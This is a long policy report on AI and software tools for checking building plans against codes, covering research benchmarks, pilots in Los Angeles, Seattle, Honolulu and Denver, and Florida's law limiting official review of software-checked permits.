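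Hand-written rules give the same answer each time, but they cover only what someone has encoded. If a city amends its code and nobody updates the program, the program will keep passing designs the amendment forbids. Correct rules can also receive the wrong input. Wan and colleagues note that the energy code's metric edition is not an exact conversion of the edition in feet. A threshold of 25,000 square feet becomes 2,300 square metres, although the exact figure is about 2,323. Their language model converts the units, so it could put a building between those two sizes on the wrong side of the threshold.

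Language models can also write the rules as scripts that check the plan. The advantage over asking the models for verdicts is that a person can read a script before anyone uses it, and the same script treats every building alike. Madireddy and colleagues tried this with 12 rules on BIM models of a house and an office building, and compared eight language models on five of the rules. They defined the success rate as the share of attempts that produced a script that ran without an error, which doesn't measure how often the verdicts were right. Grok scored 76.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 23.7 percent and ChatGPT 4.0 scored 13.2 percent, while two others never produced a script that ran without an error.

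Some of the scripts that ran seem to have tested the wrong thing. One rule requires each home to have one habitable room of at least 120 square feet and sets a minimum of 70 for the others, except kitchens. As the researchers describe it, the script applied the 120 minimum to every habitable room, so it would raise a false alarm about a lawful bedroom of 80. Another rule requires an office to have 5 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute per person, plus 0.06 per square foot of floor. The script checked only the floor-area part, so for a 1,000-square-foot office with 10 people it would accept 60 cubic feet per minute when the rule requires 110, which is a false pass. An applicant whose bedroom was wrongly flagged would probably complain and get the script corrected. Nobody has the same reason to complain about the ventilation, so feedback from users will tend to remove false alarms and leave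 false passes in place.

Mistakes can also enter at the reporting stage. The researchers had a language model write a report on door widths. It said that doors 0.90 metres wide met standard requirements, though the rule for exit doors requires 36 inches (0.914 metres). It then said that three doors were too narrow, at 0.70 metres, but gave their width as 0.78 metres in the next sentence.

Shi and colleagues trained a small language model to turn Singapore regulations into program outlines, which name and arrange a program's parts but omit their contents. They had 732 pairs of regulations and matching outlines, and kept 68 for testing. They first trained the model on the examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward outlines that resembled the correct ones. In the best case, the average number of changes needed to correct an outline fell from 29.2 to 23.0. However, the best version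 without reinforcement learning needed only 24.4, so the real gain was 1.4 changes. The average number of invented parts per outline fell from 21.6 to 18.6.

Shi and colleagues report that their model outperformed larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were given one or two examples to follow. The researchers present the outlines as a starting point for programmers, which seems the right use for them. An outline can't pass or fail a building, so the study did not measure false passes.

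### Models that read drawings

Many plans reach a reviewer as drawings, without a BIM model. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten AI models could count doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans, accepting only exact counts. Gemini 3 Pro, the best overall, counted doors correctly on 39 percent of plans and windows on 34 percent. It did much better on bedrooms (89 percent) and toilets (82 percent). The researchers suggest that this is because designers usually write "Bedroom" or "WC" on the plan, whereas a door is only a symbol.

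They also asked the models 192 questions about 21 drawings. The best models scored up to 95 percent on questions that only required reading text, but between 60 and just under 80 percent on questions about how spaces relate to each other. The researchers advise against relying on such models alone to check escape routes or travel distances.

Counting exits matters more for safety than counting windows. In Australia, most buildings other than houses need at least two exits on each floor, so a program that counts one exit as two can pass a plan that breaks the code. In *Automated Facility Enumeration for Building Compliance Checking*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 97 floor plans, and it counted the emergency exit doors correctly on 67.0 percent of them. They then added a separate program to find the doors, asked GPT-5 about each door in turn, merged duplicates and asked what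 was missing. This raised the figure to 70.1 percent, or three more plans. They call such counting a "zero-tolerance task", in which one miscount is unacceptable.

Answers marked correct may still contain mistakes, because the test compared only totals. A model that missed a real exit and counted a cupboard door instead would be marked correct. The results also don't separate counts that were too high from counts that were too low, so they don't give a false-pass rate.

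Both tests used single sheets, but a reviewer has to follow references between sheets and compare drawings with written specifications. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, with 196 tasks using real documents from public construction projects. For many of the tasks, experts planted errors, such as a reference to a sheet that did not exist. Most of the authors work for Nomic, whose document-reading tools were part of the test. The AI models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each could search files and write code.

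Average scores on broken cross-references ranged from 61 to 84 out of 100, depending on the model and tools. In another task, which was to find notes that described the wrong part of a drawing, the models scored 100 percent when the text alone revealed the error, but 5 percent when they had to follow a line from the note to the object. The first figure comes from only two test cases and the second from ten, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. In 77 percent of all runs, the model converted the drawing to plain text, which discards the layout.

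The task most like a plan check was comparing a contractor's proposed products with the project's specifications and drawings. The best score was 23.1 out of 100, and Mankodiya and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to a high rate of false alarms. Even this task compared documents with one another, not with a building code. None of these studies gave a program a complete set of permit drawings and counted the code violations it missed. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* asked a vision model to carry out the whole process, but on only two floor plans. Models released since these tests may well read drawings better.

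### Calculation, judgment and structural design

Programs are best at checking widths, heights and counts, provided they have the right data. Other clauses, such as the ventilation rule, require a calculation, and the program then also needs inputs such as the number of people in a room. Designers often have to estimate these inputs. If an estimate is too low, the program will do the arithmetic correctly but still pass a room that is too stuffy or an exit that is too narrow.

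Some clauses set no number that software can check. The English rule for Grenfell Tower's walls, for example, required adequate resistance to fire, and someone had to decide what counted as adequate. Rules like this describe a result and let the designer choose how to achieve it. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that turning such rules into computer code often takes manual work. A program could reasonably return "unknown" for a clause like this, but if it did so for every difficult clause, a person would still have to do the hardest part of the review.

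Structural design needs both calculation and judgment, and these studies barely test it. Kondratenko and colleagues left out structural members, stairs and fire-rated walls. Madireddy and colleagues included a rule on the spacing of footings and one on floor panels, but these concern distances and materials. An older program called SNACC comes closer to checking structural design. Shi and colleagues report that it caught 98.7 percent of violations of Chapter 19 of the 2009 International Building Code, which covers concrete, and that 87.6 percent of the violations it reported were real. That is a good result for one chapter, but checking a design against the written requirements for concrete does not show whether the engineer calculated the right forces.

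Zhang and colleagues mention a system in which several language models design reinforced concrete and check one another's work, though models may make the same mistakes. None of the studies described here tested whether a program could find an error planted in an engineer's load calculation, so they provide no evidence that such software would have caught the fault in the Florida bridge.

### Accuracy when most items comply

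Most items in a typical plan comply with the code, which makes overall accuracy a poor guide to safety. Let b be the share of items that break the code, m the share of those faults that the program misses, and a the share of sound items on which it raises a false alarm. Then:

accuracy = b·(1 − m) + (1 − b)·(1 − a)

Take an imaginary set of plans with 1,000 items to check, of which 20 break the code (b = 0.02), and three imaginary programs.

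| Program | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Cautious | 18 | 2 | 49 | 94.9% |
| Lenient | 10 | 10 | 5 | 98.5% |

The lenient program is the most accurate, yet it misses five times as many faults as the cautious one. The program that passes everything without checking is also more accurate than the cautious one. Faults make up 2 percent of the items, so catching all of them instead of none raises accuracy by only two percentage points. An accuracy figure from a city or a vendor therefore means little without the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

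Only 18 of the 67 faults that the cautious program reports are real, so a reviewer who investigates them all will spend most of the time on sound items and may start dismissing the warnings. The share of warnings that are real also depends on how many faults the test contained. If half the items in SNACC's test were violations (an assumption made here for illustration), its published figures would imply false alarms on about 14 percent of sound items. On the imaginary plans above, it would then report about 137 false alarms and 20 real faults, so only about 13 percent of its warnings would be real, compared with 87.6 percent in the test.

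A low miss rate can still leave many buildings with a fault. SNACC missed 1.3 percent of violations. If a program missed faults independently at that rate, it would miss at least one in about 23 percent of plan sets with 20 faults. Showing that a miss rate is low also takes a large test. To be 95 percent confident that a program misses fewer than 1 percent of faults, a tester would need to give it about 300 faults of the relevant kind and see it catch every one.

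Accuracy, like the formula for two checks, does not measure how serious an error is. A program that checked 1,000 items and missed only the joint that failed in the fatal Florida bridge collapse would have scored 99.9 percent.

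## Automated permits and AI plan checks in American cities

In January 2025, fires in and around Los Angeles destroyed more than 16,000 homes, businesses and other buildings, according to StateScoop's *AI to speed building permits in L.A. after wildfires* (2025). Thousands of owners would need permits at about the same time. That spring, California offered the city and county a free program, made by the Sydney-based company Archistar, that compares building plans with local zoning rules and building codes. Philanthropic groups covered the cost, with contributions from Amazon and Autodesk, according to Cal OES's *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool to supercharge the approval*.

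The program, first called eCheck and later PreCheck, lets homeowners and architects check their drawings before applying for a permit. They upload the drawings and get back a report that goes through the rules clause by clause. They can then correct the drawings and include a link to the report in the permit application. Using the program is optional. When LA County launched its pilot, the program checked only zoning, results could take 10 business days, and the county told early users that they would be helping to train the model.

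Many of the checks are simple comparisons. If an owner wants to rebuild roughly the same house after a fire, the program checks that the new height and footprint are no more than 10 percent larger than the old ones, so a house that was 20 feet tall may be rebuilt up to 22 feet tall. Its building-code checks include room sizes, windows, stairs, smoke alarms, attic ventilation and the extra rules for areas of very high fire hazard.

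LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), slides from a January workshop, says the program could not yet check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. The list had not changed by March, when the county presented *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026). Checking for an undersized beam was therefore outside the program's scope, much as checking the joints of the Florida bridge was outside the peer reviewer's scope.

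County planners receive the report with the application, and both workshops had an item on the need for human review. The slides contain much less information about accuracy. One includes the question "How are we checking the program for Accuracy?" with no figures after it, though the engineer presenting it may have answered aloud. According to its slide, the city works with Archistar to verify the tool. The vendor can help fix errors, but its involvement means the testing is not independent.

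In its slides, Archistar claimed that the program cuts the number of technical reviews from three or more to one, "with some cities allowing 0", but did not name those cities.

### An architect's signature in place of a plan check

Los Angeles also tried a bolder change that needed no software. Under a pilot that Mayor Karen Bass ordered in spring 2025, the city skips the plan check if a qualified architect certifies that the plans for a rebuilt house meet the state's residential code. StateScoop reported that the pilot covers single-family homes of up to three storeys that the fires destroyed, and that inspectors still check the finished work.

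Self-certification is approval without an independent check of the plans. Architects have good reason to be careful because they could lose their licence, but they can't be relied on to catch their own mistakes. Inspectors will notice a missing smoke alarm or a narrow stair, but they are much less likely to notice that a beam is too small for its load, because that takes a calculation.

An architect could also combine the two schemes in a way neither seems designed for, by running plans through PreCheck until it reported no problems and then certifying them. PreCheck would then be the only outside check before construction, and nobody but the design team would have looked at the structure.

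The city's building department was to evaluate the self-certification pilot after its first year, which ended in spring 2026. Día Día News' *Reformas que permiten agilizar los permisos para el desarrollo de viviendas* reports that at about that time Bass extended self-certification to some commercial renovations across the city. The head of a company that manages permit applications, speaking beside her, said that permit times for fire rebuilds had fallen by up to 80 percent. That figure doesn't show whether more faults got through. To find out, the department would have to compare what inspectors found in self-certified houses with what they found in houses whose plans it had checked, and even that comparison would miss faults that inspectors can't see.

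### The officials' case

Officials have a strong case for automation, partly because so many applications are flawed. Seattle's innovation team reviewed thousands of correction letters and found that 50 to 70 percent of applications arrived incomplete or incorrect, according to the City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle’s Permitting Process*. The city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* found that a typical small housing project goes through 2.6 rounds of intake screening, in which staff check that all the documents are there, and then 3.7 rounds of plan review. Each round takes about a month. An applicant can therefore wait weeks to learn that a site plan has no scale, which a program could have pointed out the same day.

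These delays keep people out of homes. Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* cites a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Urban Economics*, which estimated that cutting approval times for apartment projects in Los Angeles by 25 percent could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24 percent. Most of the tools described here check houses and other small dwellings, so the estimate is better evidence of how much delay limits housing production than of how much the tools will increase it.

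Automated checks also treat applicants more consistently. An architect who has worked in a city for 20 years knows what each reviewer likes to see, unlike a family building its first house, but a program gives both the same list of requirements. The checks may make buildings safer too, by freeing reviewers from clerical work. One Seattle reviewer said that CivCheck, the program the city tested, picked out common minor corrections and left more time for complicated code issues. Such help might have been useful to the overworked surveyor who approved Grenfell Tower's cladding.

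Cities can get some of the gain without AI. After Seattle's drainage reviewers rewrote their guides and made help videos, the share of first submissions they approved rose from 1 percent to more than 20 percent. The safety benefit also depends on whether the city lets reviewers spend the time they save on harder questions or cuts their jobs.

### Honolulu and Denver

Honolulu launched CivCheck to the public for residential permits in December 2025. Sequeira reports that Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, who runs the city's permitting department, made clear to the vendor that she did not want to replace staff. She wanted them to spend less time reading incomplete applications and more time meeting applicants.

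In the first quarter of 2026, applications that went through CivCheck averaged 1.4 rounds of review against 3.4 for others, 7.7 corrections against 23.5, and 32.5 days to a decision against 73. These averages are based on only 19 permits that went through CivCheck and 17 that did not, according to the City and County of Honolulu's *City earns national AI 50 award for, innovative permit review technology* (2026). The figures come from a performance report by Clariti, the software company that owns CivCheck.

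With groups this small, a few well-prepared applicants could account for much of the difference, especially if better-prepared applicants were more likely to use the tool. The comparison was also made less than four months after the launch and covers only permits with a completed review, so it may leave out the slowest CivCheck applications. Honolulu had also introduced a new online permitting platform, and the median wait for a new building permit was already falling over a period that began months before CivCheck's launch.

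The drop in corrections is also hard to interpret because applicants may have fixed their mistakes before submitting, which is the purpose of the tool, or reviewers may have looked less carefully at plans that had already passed a check. Honolulu could tell these explanations apart by having a second group of reviewers read some of the plans without knowing which ones had been through CivCheck.

In March 2026, Denver's city council voted 10 to 1 to approve a five-year, $4.6 million contract for CivCheck. The dissenter, Flor Alvidrez, cited reports of AI systems misinterpreting complex rules. According to Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract* (2026), local architects had told her that current tools might not be ready for the full complexity of building codes and individual sites. Robert Peek of the Denver Permitting Office replied, in effect, that the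 city would start small and add modules as the tool proved effective.

Denver accepted about 37 percent of applications on the first round and wants to reach 80 percent. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 37 percent covers a whole year of applications and predates the new permitting office's more focused approach. Denver7's *Denver could turn to artificial intelligence for faster building permitting* reports the target as 80 percent of projects submitted through CivCheck. If careful applicants use CivCheck more than others do, the rate will rise even if the tool has no effect.

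Denver was cutting staff at the same time. Its planning department, which works with the permitting office, went from 310 budgeted positions to 251 for 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract*. A budget deficit caused the cuts, and the layoffs came before the contract, so the software did not replace the 59 lost positions. The time it saves at intake can't make up for them either. Peek spoke of saving 5 to 10 minutes on each of about 1,000 applications a month, which is 83 to 167 hours, or roughly one employee's working month at the top end. Raising first-round acceptance from 37 to 80 percent would save more, sparing staff at least 430 repeat screenings a month, or another 215 hours at half an hour each. Together these savings equal the work of two or three employees. Savings in plan review could be larger but are harder to predict.

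Another council member, Sarah Parady, noted that the money could have gone towards staff and asked for the results to be checked after a year. Seattle faces similar budget pressure. *Seattle Permit Fees Get Another Hike Amid Development Slump* (Packer, 2026) reports that the city's permitting department is preparing to cut 34 positions even as it raises building permit fees by 10.7 percent.

Denver has promised that people will keep the final say. Peek told the council committee that staff would "still provide final review for accuracy", and told Denver7 that they would do so even if the tool made mistakes. It is unclear when the service started. PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits* (2026) reported that it was introduced in April, but Peek had earlier said that development would begin in April and that applicants could use it from late summer or early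 autumn.

### Where the accuracy figures come from

The most detailed public test of CivCheck took place in Seattle between March and October 2025. The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (2026) summarised the tool's completeness checks as 87 percent accurate and its design checks as 92 percent accurate, but the two figures measure different things.

The 87 percent comes from 29 applications that staff had already screened at intake, recording 90 reasons for rejecting them. CivCheck's employees set up 34 checks and ran the same applications through their program. The program was not set up to check for 35 of the 90 reasons. It found 48 of the other 55, a catch rate of 87 percent. Its catch rate for all 90 was 53 percent.

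The program also flagged four applications for lacking terrain surveys that staff had waived. One site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. A program could be written to allow that exception, but only if someone anticipated it.

The 92 percent comes from 57 applications in plan review. Reviewers checked the plans as usual and then looked at the program's verdicts, which covered up to 67 checks per application. This order was a good choice because reviewers examined the plans before the software could influence them. They commented on 86 of the program's 1,262 verdicts, and the city took their silence on the other 1,176 as agreement.

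That assumption was too generous. The city also compared the program's verdicts with the reviewers' final decisions, and they agreed on 91.7 percent. If that figure covers the same 1,262 checks, the program and the reviewers disagreed on about 105, at least 19 more than the reviewers commented on. Some reviewers evidently disagreed with the program without saying so.

Most of the disagreements were in the dangerous direction. The program passed something the reviewer wanted corrected in 6.4 percent of checks, and flagged something the reviewer accepted in 1.9 percent. The false passes come to about 81, or 1.4 per application. They did no harm in the pilot because the reviewers caught them. If the program had been approving the plans, the average applicant would have received a permit with at least one of these faults.

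The 6.4 percent is a share of all checks, most of which concerned items with nothing wrong, so it is not a miss rate. The miss rate depends on how many items the reviewers sent back for correction, and the figures don't include that number. The table shows the miss rate under three assumptions about that number, along with the score of a hypothetical program that passes everything.

| Share of items needing correction (assumed) | CivCheck's miss rate | Agreement if a program passed everything |
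|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 20% | 32% | 80% |
| 30% | 21% | 70% |

If one item in ten needed correction, a program that passed every item would score 90 percent, barely below CivCheck's 91.7 percent. If three in ten did, CivCheck was finding most of the faults. Seattle could settle the question by publishing the share of items that needed correction.

Another weakness of agreement as a measure is that a fault missed by both the reviewer and the program counts as a success. A city thinking of removing the reviewer also needs to know which problems the program would miss because it was never set up to check for them. Only two of the 67 checks were labelled "structural", one on general design criteria and the other on foundation drainage.

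The City of Seattle recommended a trial in which applicants could choose to use the tool to check for completeness only, before the normal review. It noted that building codes deal with life safety, which limits how far the city can simplify them to suit a machine.

Clariti's *How Seattle is Using AI to Address the Root Cause* makes a bolder claim about the same pilot, projecting a saving of 81 days per permit at intake, although the median application in the city's sample spent only 54.5 days there. The city projected a saving of up to 46 days, assuming that the program could do every intake check and that applicants would fix every error. With the checks CivCheck actually ran, the projected saving was about 25 days.

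Peek told Denver's council committee that results in other cities included "99% alignment with reviewer expectations". Colorado Politics lists Honolulu, Vancouver, New York and Seattle as places already using such tools, but Seattle's figure was 92 percent. The 99 percent may describe a narrower set of checks or a later version of the program. Peek's statement did not include the number of plans, a definition of alignment or a miss rate, so it is poor support for a $4.6 million contract.

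### Permits that no plan reviewer reads

Some cities have already removed the human reviewer from some permit approvals, mostly for small jobs, and rooftop solar has gone furthest. SolarAPP+, a web program developed at the federal government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, checks an installer's answers against fixed rules and can clear a standard system for a permit without a plan reviewer. The City of Tucson's *Permit Review Lanes* puts SolarAPP+ applications in a same-day lane and other new solar installations in a lane with a 30-day goal. Same-day service leaves little time for a person to review the application, though it does not prove that nobody does.

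California has pushed its cities toward automated permits by law. Under a 2022 statute on solar permits, Culver City offers "instantaneous plan review and approval" through a program called Symbium (City of Culver City, *Now Available*, 2026). In Dos Palos, Symbium checks the contractor's licence and emails the completed application to the city, which issues the permit once the applicant pays the fee.

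Bakersfield gives the clearest description of what the software replaced. The city uses Symbium for permits covering solar panels, electrical panel upgrades, home car chargers and new roofs. Its development director told Lorinc, in *AI is shaking up local permitting processes*, that a staff member used to spend 30 minutes to an hour on each review, which is now instantaneous. The city manager said in KERO's *No lines, no paperwork Bakersfield permits go digital* that applicants need 10 to 15 minutes for the whole process.

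Instant permits seem a reasonable place to start because the jobs are small and repetitive, and Symbium applies rules that people have translated into code. Applicants describe the job in a structured form, so the software doesn't have to read drawings. Culver City limits instant permits to certain classes of licensed contractor.

A wrong entry can still cause a false pass, for instance if an installer gives the wrong capacity for an electrical panel. People wrote the new system's rules and fill in its forms, so human error is still possible, although Bakersfield's development director said of the system that "there's no human error". The remaining protection is the inspector who visits after the installation and sees the actual panel.

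Inspection results are therefore the best evidence of whether SolarAPP+ and Symbium work, and much better than processing times. Symbium's chief executive told KERO that the program is always 100 percent accurate and that every installation so far had confirmed this. Bakersfield had issued just over 500 permits through it by then. Most of those jobs were probably sound already, so a good record is weak evidence that the program catches faults. A fairer test would compare inspection failures for automated permits with those for similar jobs that a person had reviewed, ideally with inspectors who didn't know which was which.

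In September 2025 Lancaster, another California city, agreed to use software from Labrynth, a company whose earlier customers were contractors, according to Construction Dive. The software screens applications before applicants submit them. The city's mayor, Rex Parris, said in an email that "Our city staff still sign off on every permit", according to Route Fifty's *California cities turn to AI to streamline permitting* (2025). The city's community development director later described the AI checking to Lorinc as a small pilot. On that evidence, Lancaster uses AI for a pre-check and leaves approval to its staff. But a mayor's email is weaker evidence than a written rule, and this one does not show how much the staff check before they sign.

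Bakersfield is also working with Symbium to automate permits for backyard cottages, which now take almost three months and sometimes four. The hope is for nearly instant permits for cottages built from generic plans that the city provides. City staff could spend far more time checking each plan before offering it than a single cottage would justify, but any fault they missed would appear in every cottage built from that plan.

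### From pre-check to fast lane

Final human review is a safeguard only if reviewers check applications carefully. Labrynth's chief executive told Route Fifty that when an application arrived with his company's logo and validation report, the city would know that it met almost all the requirements and could move it "straight through". Reviewers given that assurance may rely too heavily on the report, a tendency known as automation bias.

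In February 2026 the council of Port Orchard, a small city in Washington state, approved a free one-year pilot of PermittableAI, which screens plans for single-family houses. The city's development director said that in the long term the company would like a fast track in which screened plans get "a more cursory review by city staff", but that it was too early to know whether this would work (Kitsap Daily News, *New AI tool to streamline residential building permits in PO*, 2026).

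The only supporting figure so far comes from McCormick Communities, a developer that uses the tool on its own plans and would benefit from a quicker review. It says the tool catches about 85 percent of the comments city staff make. Port Orchard intends to run its own test by uploading past permits and comparing the tool's corrections with those its reviewers made. If the 85 percent figure holds up, a cursory review would still have to find the remaining 15 percent, which are likely to include the harder problems.

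Clariti's co-chief executive, by contrast, told Sequeira that the company's tool is only a fact-checker and that the planner is responsible for vetting the information properly. But vendors also market these tools as time-savers, and planners save less time if they vet everything properly.

Federal money will spread the practice. Sequeira reports that the housing law Congress passed in summer 2026 created an Innovation Fund of $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting. The Department of Housing and Urban Development is separately offering up to $3 million in grants for automated building-code permitting systems. Applicants include Syracuse, New York; Mobile, Alabama; and Richland, Washington. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has put $750,000 of its own money into an AI program.

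Syracuse's chief information officer said the city would ask vendors who owns the data and how their algorithms work. The city should also ask how many faults the program misses, on what kinds of plan, and who counted them. Few small cities can afford to build a set of faulty plans for testing software, and it would be wasteful for each to build its own. The federal government could pay for one set, keep it secret from vendors, and make every grant conditional on publishing the test results.

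## Florida's law on software review by private plan checkers

Building owners in Florida can hire a private engineer, architect or licensed building code administrator to check their plans in place of the local building department, and for some small jobs the checker may use software to do it. Since 1 July 2026, the law has forbidden the building official to repeat that review. In Seattle and Honolulu, by contrast, city staff still review the plans after software has screened them.

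Florida regulates hired checkers, which it calls private providers, under section 553.791 of the Florida Statutes (current text in the Florida Senate's *Alternative plans review and inspection*, 2026). The legislature created the private provider system in 2002, the year Florida's first statewide building code replaced a patchwork of local codes. Ten years earlier, Hurricane Andrew had easily destroyed buildings that supposedly met the strongest local code, according to legislative staff in the Florida House of Representatives' *Building Permits and Inspections* (2026).

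A private provider may use software only for a "single-trade" plan review, which covers one construction trade such as plumbing or electrical work. The law's examples include solar panels, home batteries, water heaters, replacement windows, and new roofs that involve no structural alteration. A single-trade job can still raise a structural question. If an owner replaces light shingles with heavy concrete tiles, someone needs to check that the unaltered roof frame can carry them.

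The law refers to any "automated or software-based plans review system", so it covers both language models and fixed-rule programs like those California cities use for solar permits.

### One battery, from software to final certificate

Suppose a family wants a battery on the garage wall to store power from its solar panels. With the family's written authorisation, the contractor hires an engineer as the private provider. The contractor types the details of the job into a program, which reports that the design complies with the electrical code. But the contractor has entered the main electrical panel's capacity as 200 amps, when it is 125.

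The engineer swears that the plans comply, and the contractor applies for a permit. The application can contain the information that the software reviewed instead of the drawings, so the building department may never receive them. If a figure in that information is wrong, the official sees the same wrong figure.

The official may check whether the forms are complete and may look at the plans for matters outside the building code, such as floodplain rules and local ordinances. The fire code is also separate, so the family still needs any approval that code requires, which could matter for a battery.

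The official has five business days to tell the applicant in writing that a document is incomplete if the application is for a single-trade job on a one- or two-family house, and ten business days for other jobs. If an application with the five-day limit arrives on a Monday and the official sends no notice by the following Monday, the law treats the permit as approved ("deemed approval"), and the official must issue it on Tuesday. A notice stops the deadline from running, but once the applicant has sent corrections, the official may raise only the issues in the first notice.

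After the contractor installs the battery, the engineer or an employee inspects it in person or remotely. An inspector who reads the label on the electrical panel will catch the mistake, but one watching a video of the battery may not. The engineer's firm then certifies under oath that the work complies. The official has two business days to issue the final certificate or say which documents are incomplete. If the official does neither, the certificate takes effect automatically.

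| Step | Who acts | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Software | The details the contractor typed in |
| Sworn statement | Engineer | The software's verdict, and perhaps the plans |
| Permit | Building official | Whether the documents are complete, and rules outside the building code |
| Inspection | Engineer or employee | The installed battery, in person or remotely |
| Final certificate | Building official | Whether the inspection documents are complete |

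The official issues both the permit and the final certificate without comparing either the design or the battery with the building code.

The family could have hired the engineer only for the plan review and left the inspection to the city. The city's inspector would then have been the first person to see the panel who had no tie to the contractor. But the law lets officials require owners who use a private plan reviewer to use a private inspector too, if their department has adopted a policy on this. A department short of inspectors has a reason to adopt one, but it would do better to keep doing the inspections itself on jobs that software has reviewed.

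### What the engineer swears to

The engineer swears, to the best of their "knowledge and belief", that "the plans were reviewed by the affiant" (the person swearing the statement) and that the plans comply with the applicable codes.

The law does not define "reviewed". On a strict reading, engineers must examine the plans themselves and may use the software only as an aid. On a looser reading, running the program and accepting its result counts as a review, since the same subsection allows a private provider to use such a program to review plans. Wording elsewhere in the law doesn't settle which reading is correct, because the sworn statement names the engineer as the reviewer while the definition of a permit application refers to information "reviewed by" the software.

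A careful engineer would follow the strict reading. The words "knowledge and belief" offer some protection if the plans turn out not to comply, because an engineer can honestly believe that they do. They offer much less protection to an engineer who has not looked at the plans, because that engineer would know it. Even on the strict reading, the law does not specify how closely an engineer has to look.

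The engineer must also check whatever the software doesn't. The program need only be designed to check "one or more applicable codes", but the sworn statement covers the whole Florida Building Code and any local technical amendments. If the program checks only the electrical code and the engineer doesn't separately check that the wall can hold the battery, the sworn statement will cover something nobody has checked.

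Section 553.791 sets no standard of accuracy for the software and doesn't require anyone to test it or record which version produced the result. A Senate bill, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to alternative plans review and inspections* (2025), would have required the person swearing the statement to name any software used. The bill died in committee in June 2025, according to the Florida Senate's *Alternative Plans Review and Inspections* (2025), and the House bill that became law has no such requirement.

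If someone discovered that a program had been passing undersized electrical panels for a year, that omission would prevent a department from relying on its sworn statements to find the affected houses. A city cannot correct this itself, because the law stops local governments from requiring extra forms or setting stricter standards than the state's.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Florida Senate's *Alternative plans review and inspection* (2024) sets out the law before it addressed software. Officials had 20 business days to issue the permit or list the features of the plans that violated the building code, or 10 if an engineer or architect had put a professional seal on the sworn statement. The law already deemed an application approved if officials missed the deadline.

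The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/CS/HB 683* (2025) became chapter 2025-140 of Florida's laws. It allowed private plan checkers to use software for single-trade plan reviews and added solar and battery work to the list of examples of single-trade work. It also cut the deadline for these reviews on houses to five business days. A public official could still read the plans after the software review and object to a code violation.

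The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2026-63* (2026), which the governor approved on 6 May 2026, removed that check. The official's notice may now list only incomplete forms and documents.

| | Before July 2025 | From July 2025 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for single-trade plan reviews | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for single-trade plans for a house, without a seal | 20 business days | 5 business days | 5 business days |
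| Deadline for most other plans, without a seal | 20 business days | 20 business days | 10 business days |
| What the official's notice may list | Code violations | Code violations | Incomplete documents |
| Official's right to visit the site to verify that private inspections take place | "As often as necessary" | "As often as necessary" | Deleted |

The 2026 act also ended the private provider's duty to tell the official roughly when an inspection would take place. An official may now inspect work that a private provider has passed only if the official knows the provider did not carry out the required inspections, and must first set out the evidence in writing. The House staff analysis describes a looser test, under which knowing the inspection forms were incomplete or incorrect would be enough, but that test is not in the enacted text.

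Not all local governments describe the 2026 act correctly. *HB 803 as it relates to PRIVATE PROVIDERS*, an information sheet from the Town of Lake Park, says the official may still visit the site to verify that inspections are taking place, but the act deleted that right. The sheet also describes deemed approval as new.

### When the official notices a violation anyway

Subsection 8 bars the official from reviewing plans that a private provider has found compliant, except for matters outside the building code. Under subsection 12, if an engineer or architect has sealed the sworn statement, the official must either issue the permit within ten business days or identify the features of the plans that violate the code, citing chapter and section. The two subsections are hard to reconcile, because it is unclear how an official could identify those features without reviewing the plans.

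Suppose the family's house is in a flood zone and the application does include a drawing. The official opens it to check the battery's height, which the law allows, and notices that the electrical panel is rated at 125 amps. Under subsection 8, the official's notice may mention only incomplete documents. Under subsection 12, if the engineer has used a seal, the official should name the violation. Subsection 17 also lets an official deny a permit when plans don't comply. But the sentence granting this power ends with the condition that the violation pose an immediate threat to public safety, and it is unclear whether the condition applies to denials or only to stop-work orders.

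Subsection 12 could be read as an exception that still lets officials do a full code review when the statement carries a seal. Oddly, officials could then check the work of engineers and architects who use their seals more closely than that of building code administrators. The earlier law suggests a simpler explanation. The seal used to shorten the official's deadline from 20 days to ten, which rewarded the engineer's or architect's professional standing. In 2026 the legislature cut the general deadline to ten days and ended the code review, but left the old rule on seals almost unchanged.

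According to the House staff analysis, the bill "limits review to whether or not documents are complete". This supports treating subsection 12 as a leftover, although the analysis is, by its own account, not an official statement of what the legislature intended. But Berkey (2026), in the law-firm summary *What Florida HB 803 (2026) Means for Municipalities, Counties, and Developers*, describes the ten days as time "to review plans or issue permits".

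The law most plausibly lets officials act on a violation they come across but not go looking for one, though a court could disagree. The deadlines also conflict. Subsection 8 gives the official five business days for the family's battery, and subsection 12 gives ten. A cautious official would send the notice within five days, cite the code and expect a dispute. If a meeting with the private provider doesn't settle it, the dispute goes to the local board of appeals, where there is one, and then to the Florida Building Commission.

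### What stands in for the public check

The law keeps several safeguards. The first bars private providers from reviewing any building that they or their firms designed or built. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but a contractor can still send all its work to one reviewer, who might lose the business by failing too many jobs. The designer of the Florida International University bridge also chose its own reviewer, and England has since ended developers' choice of checker for tall residential blocks. The ban also does not cover software, so the engineer may review the battery installation with the same program that the contractor used to design it. That would not be an independent check.

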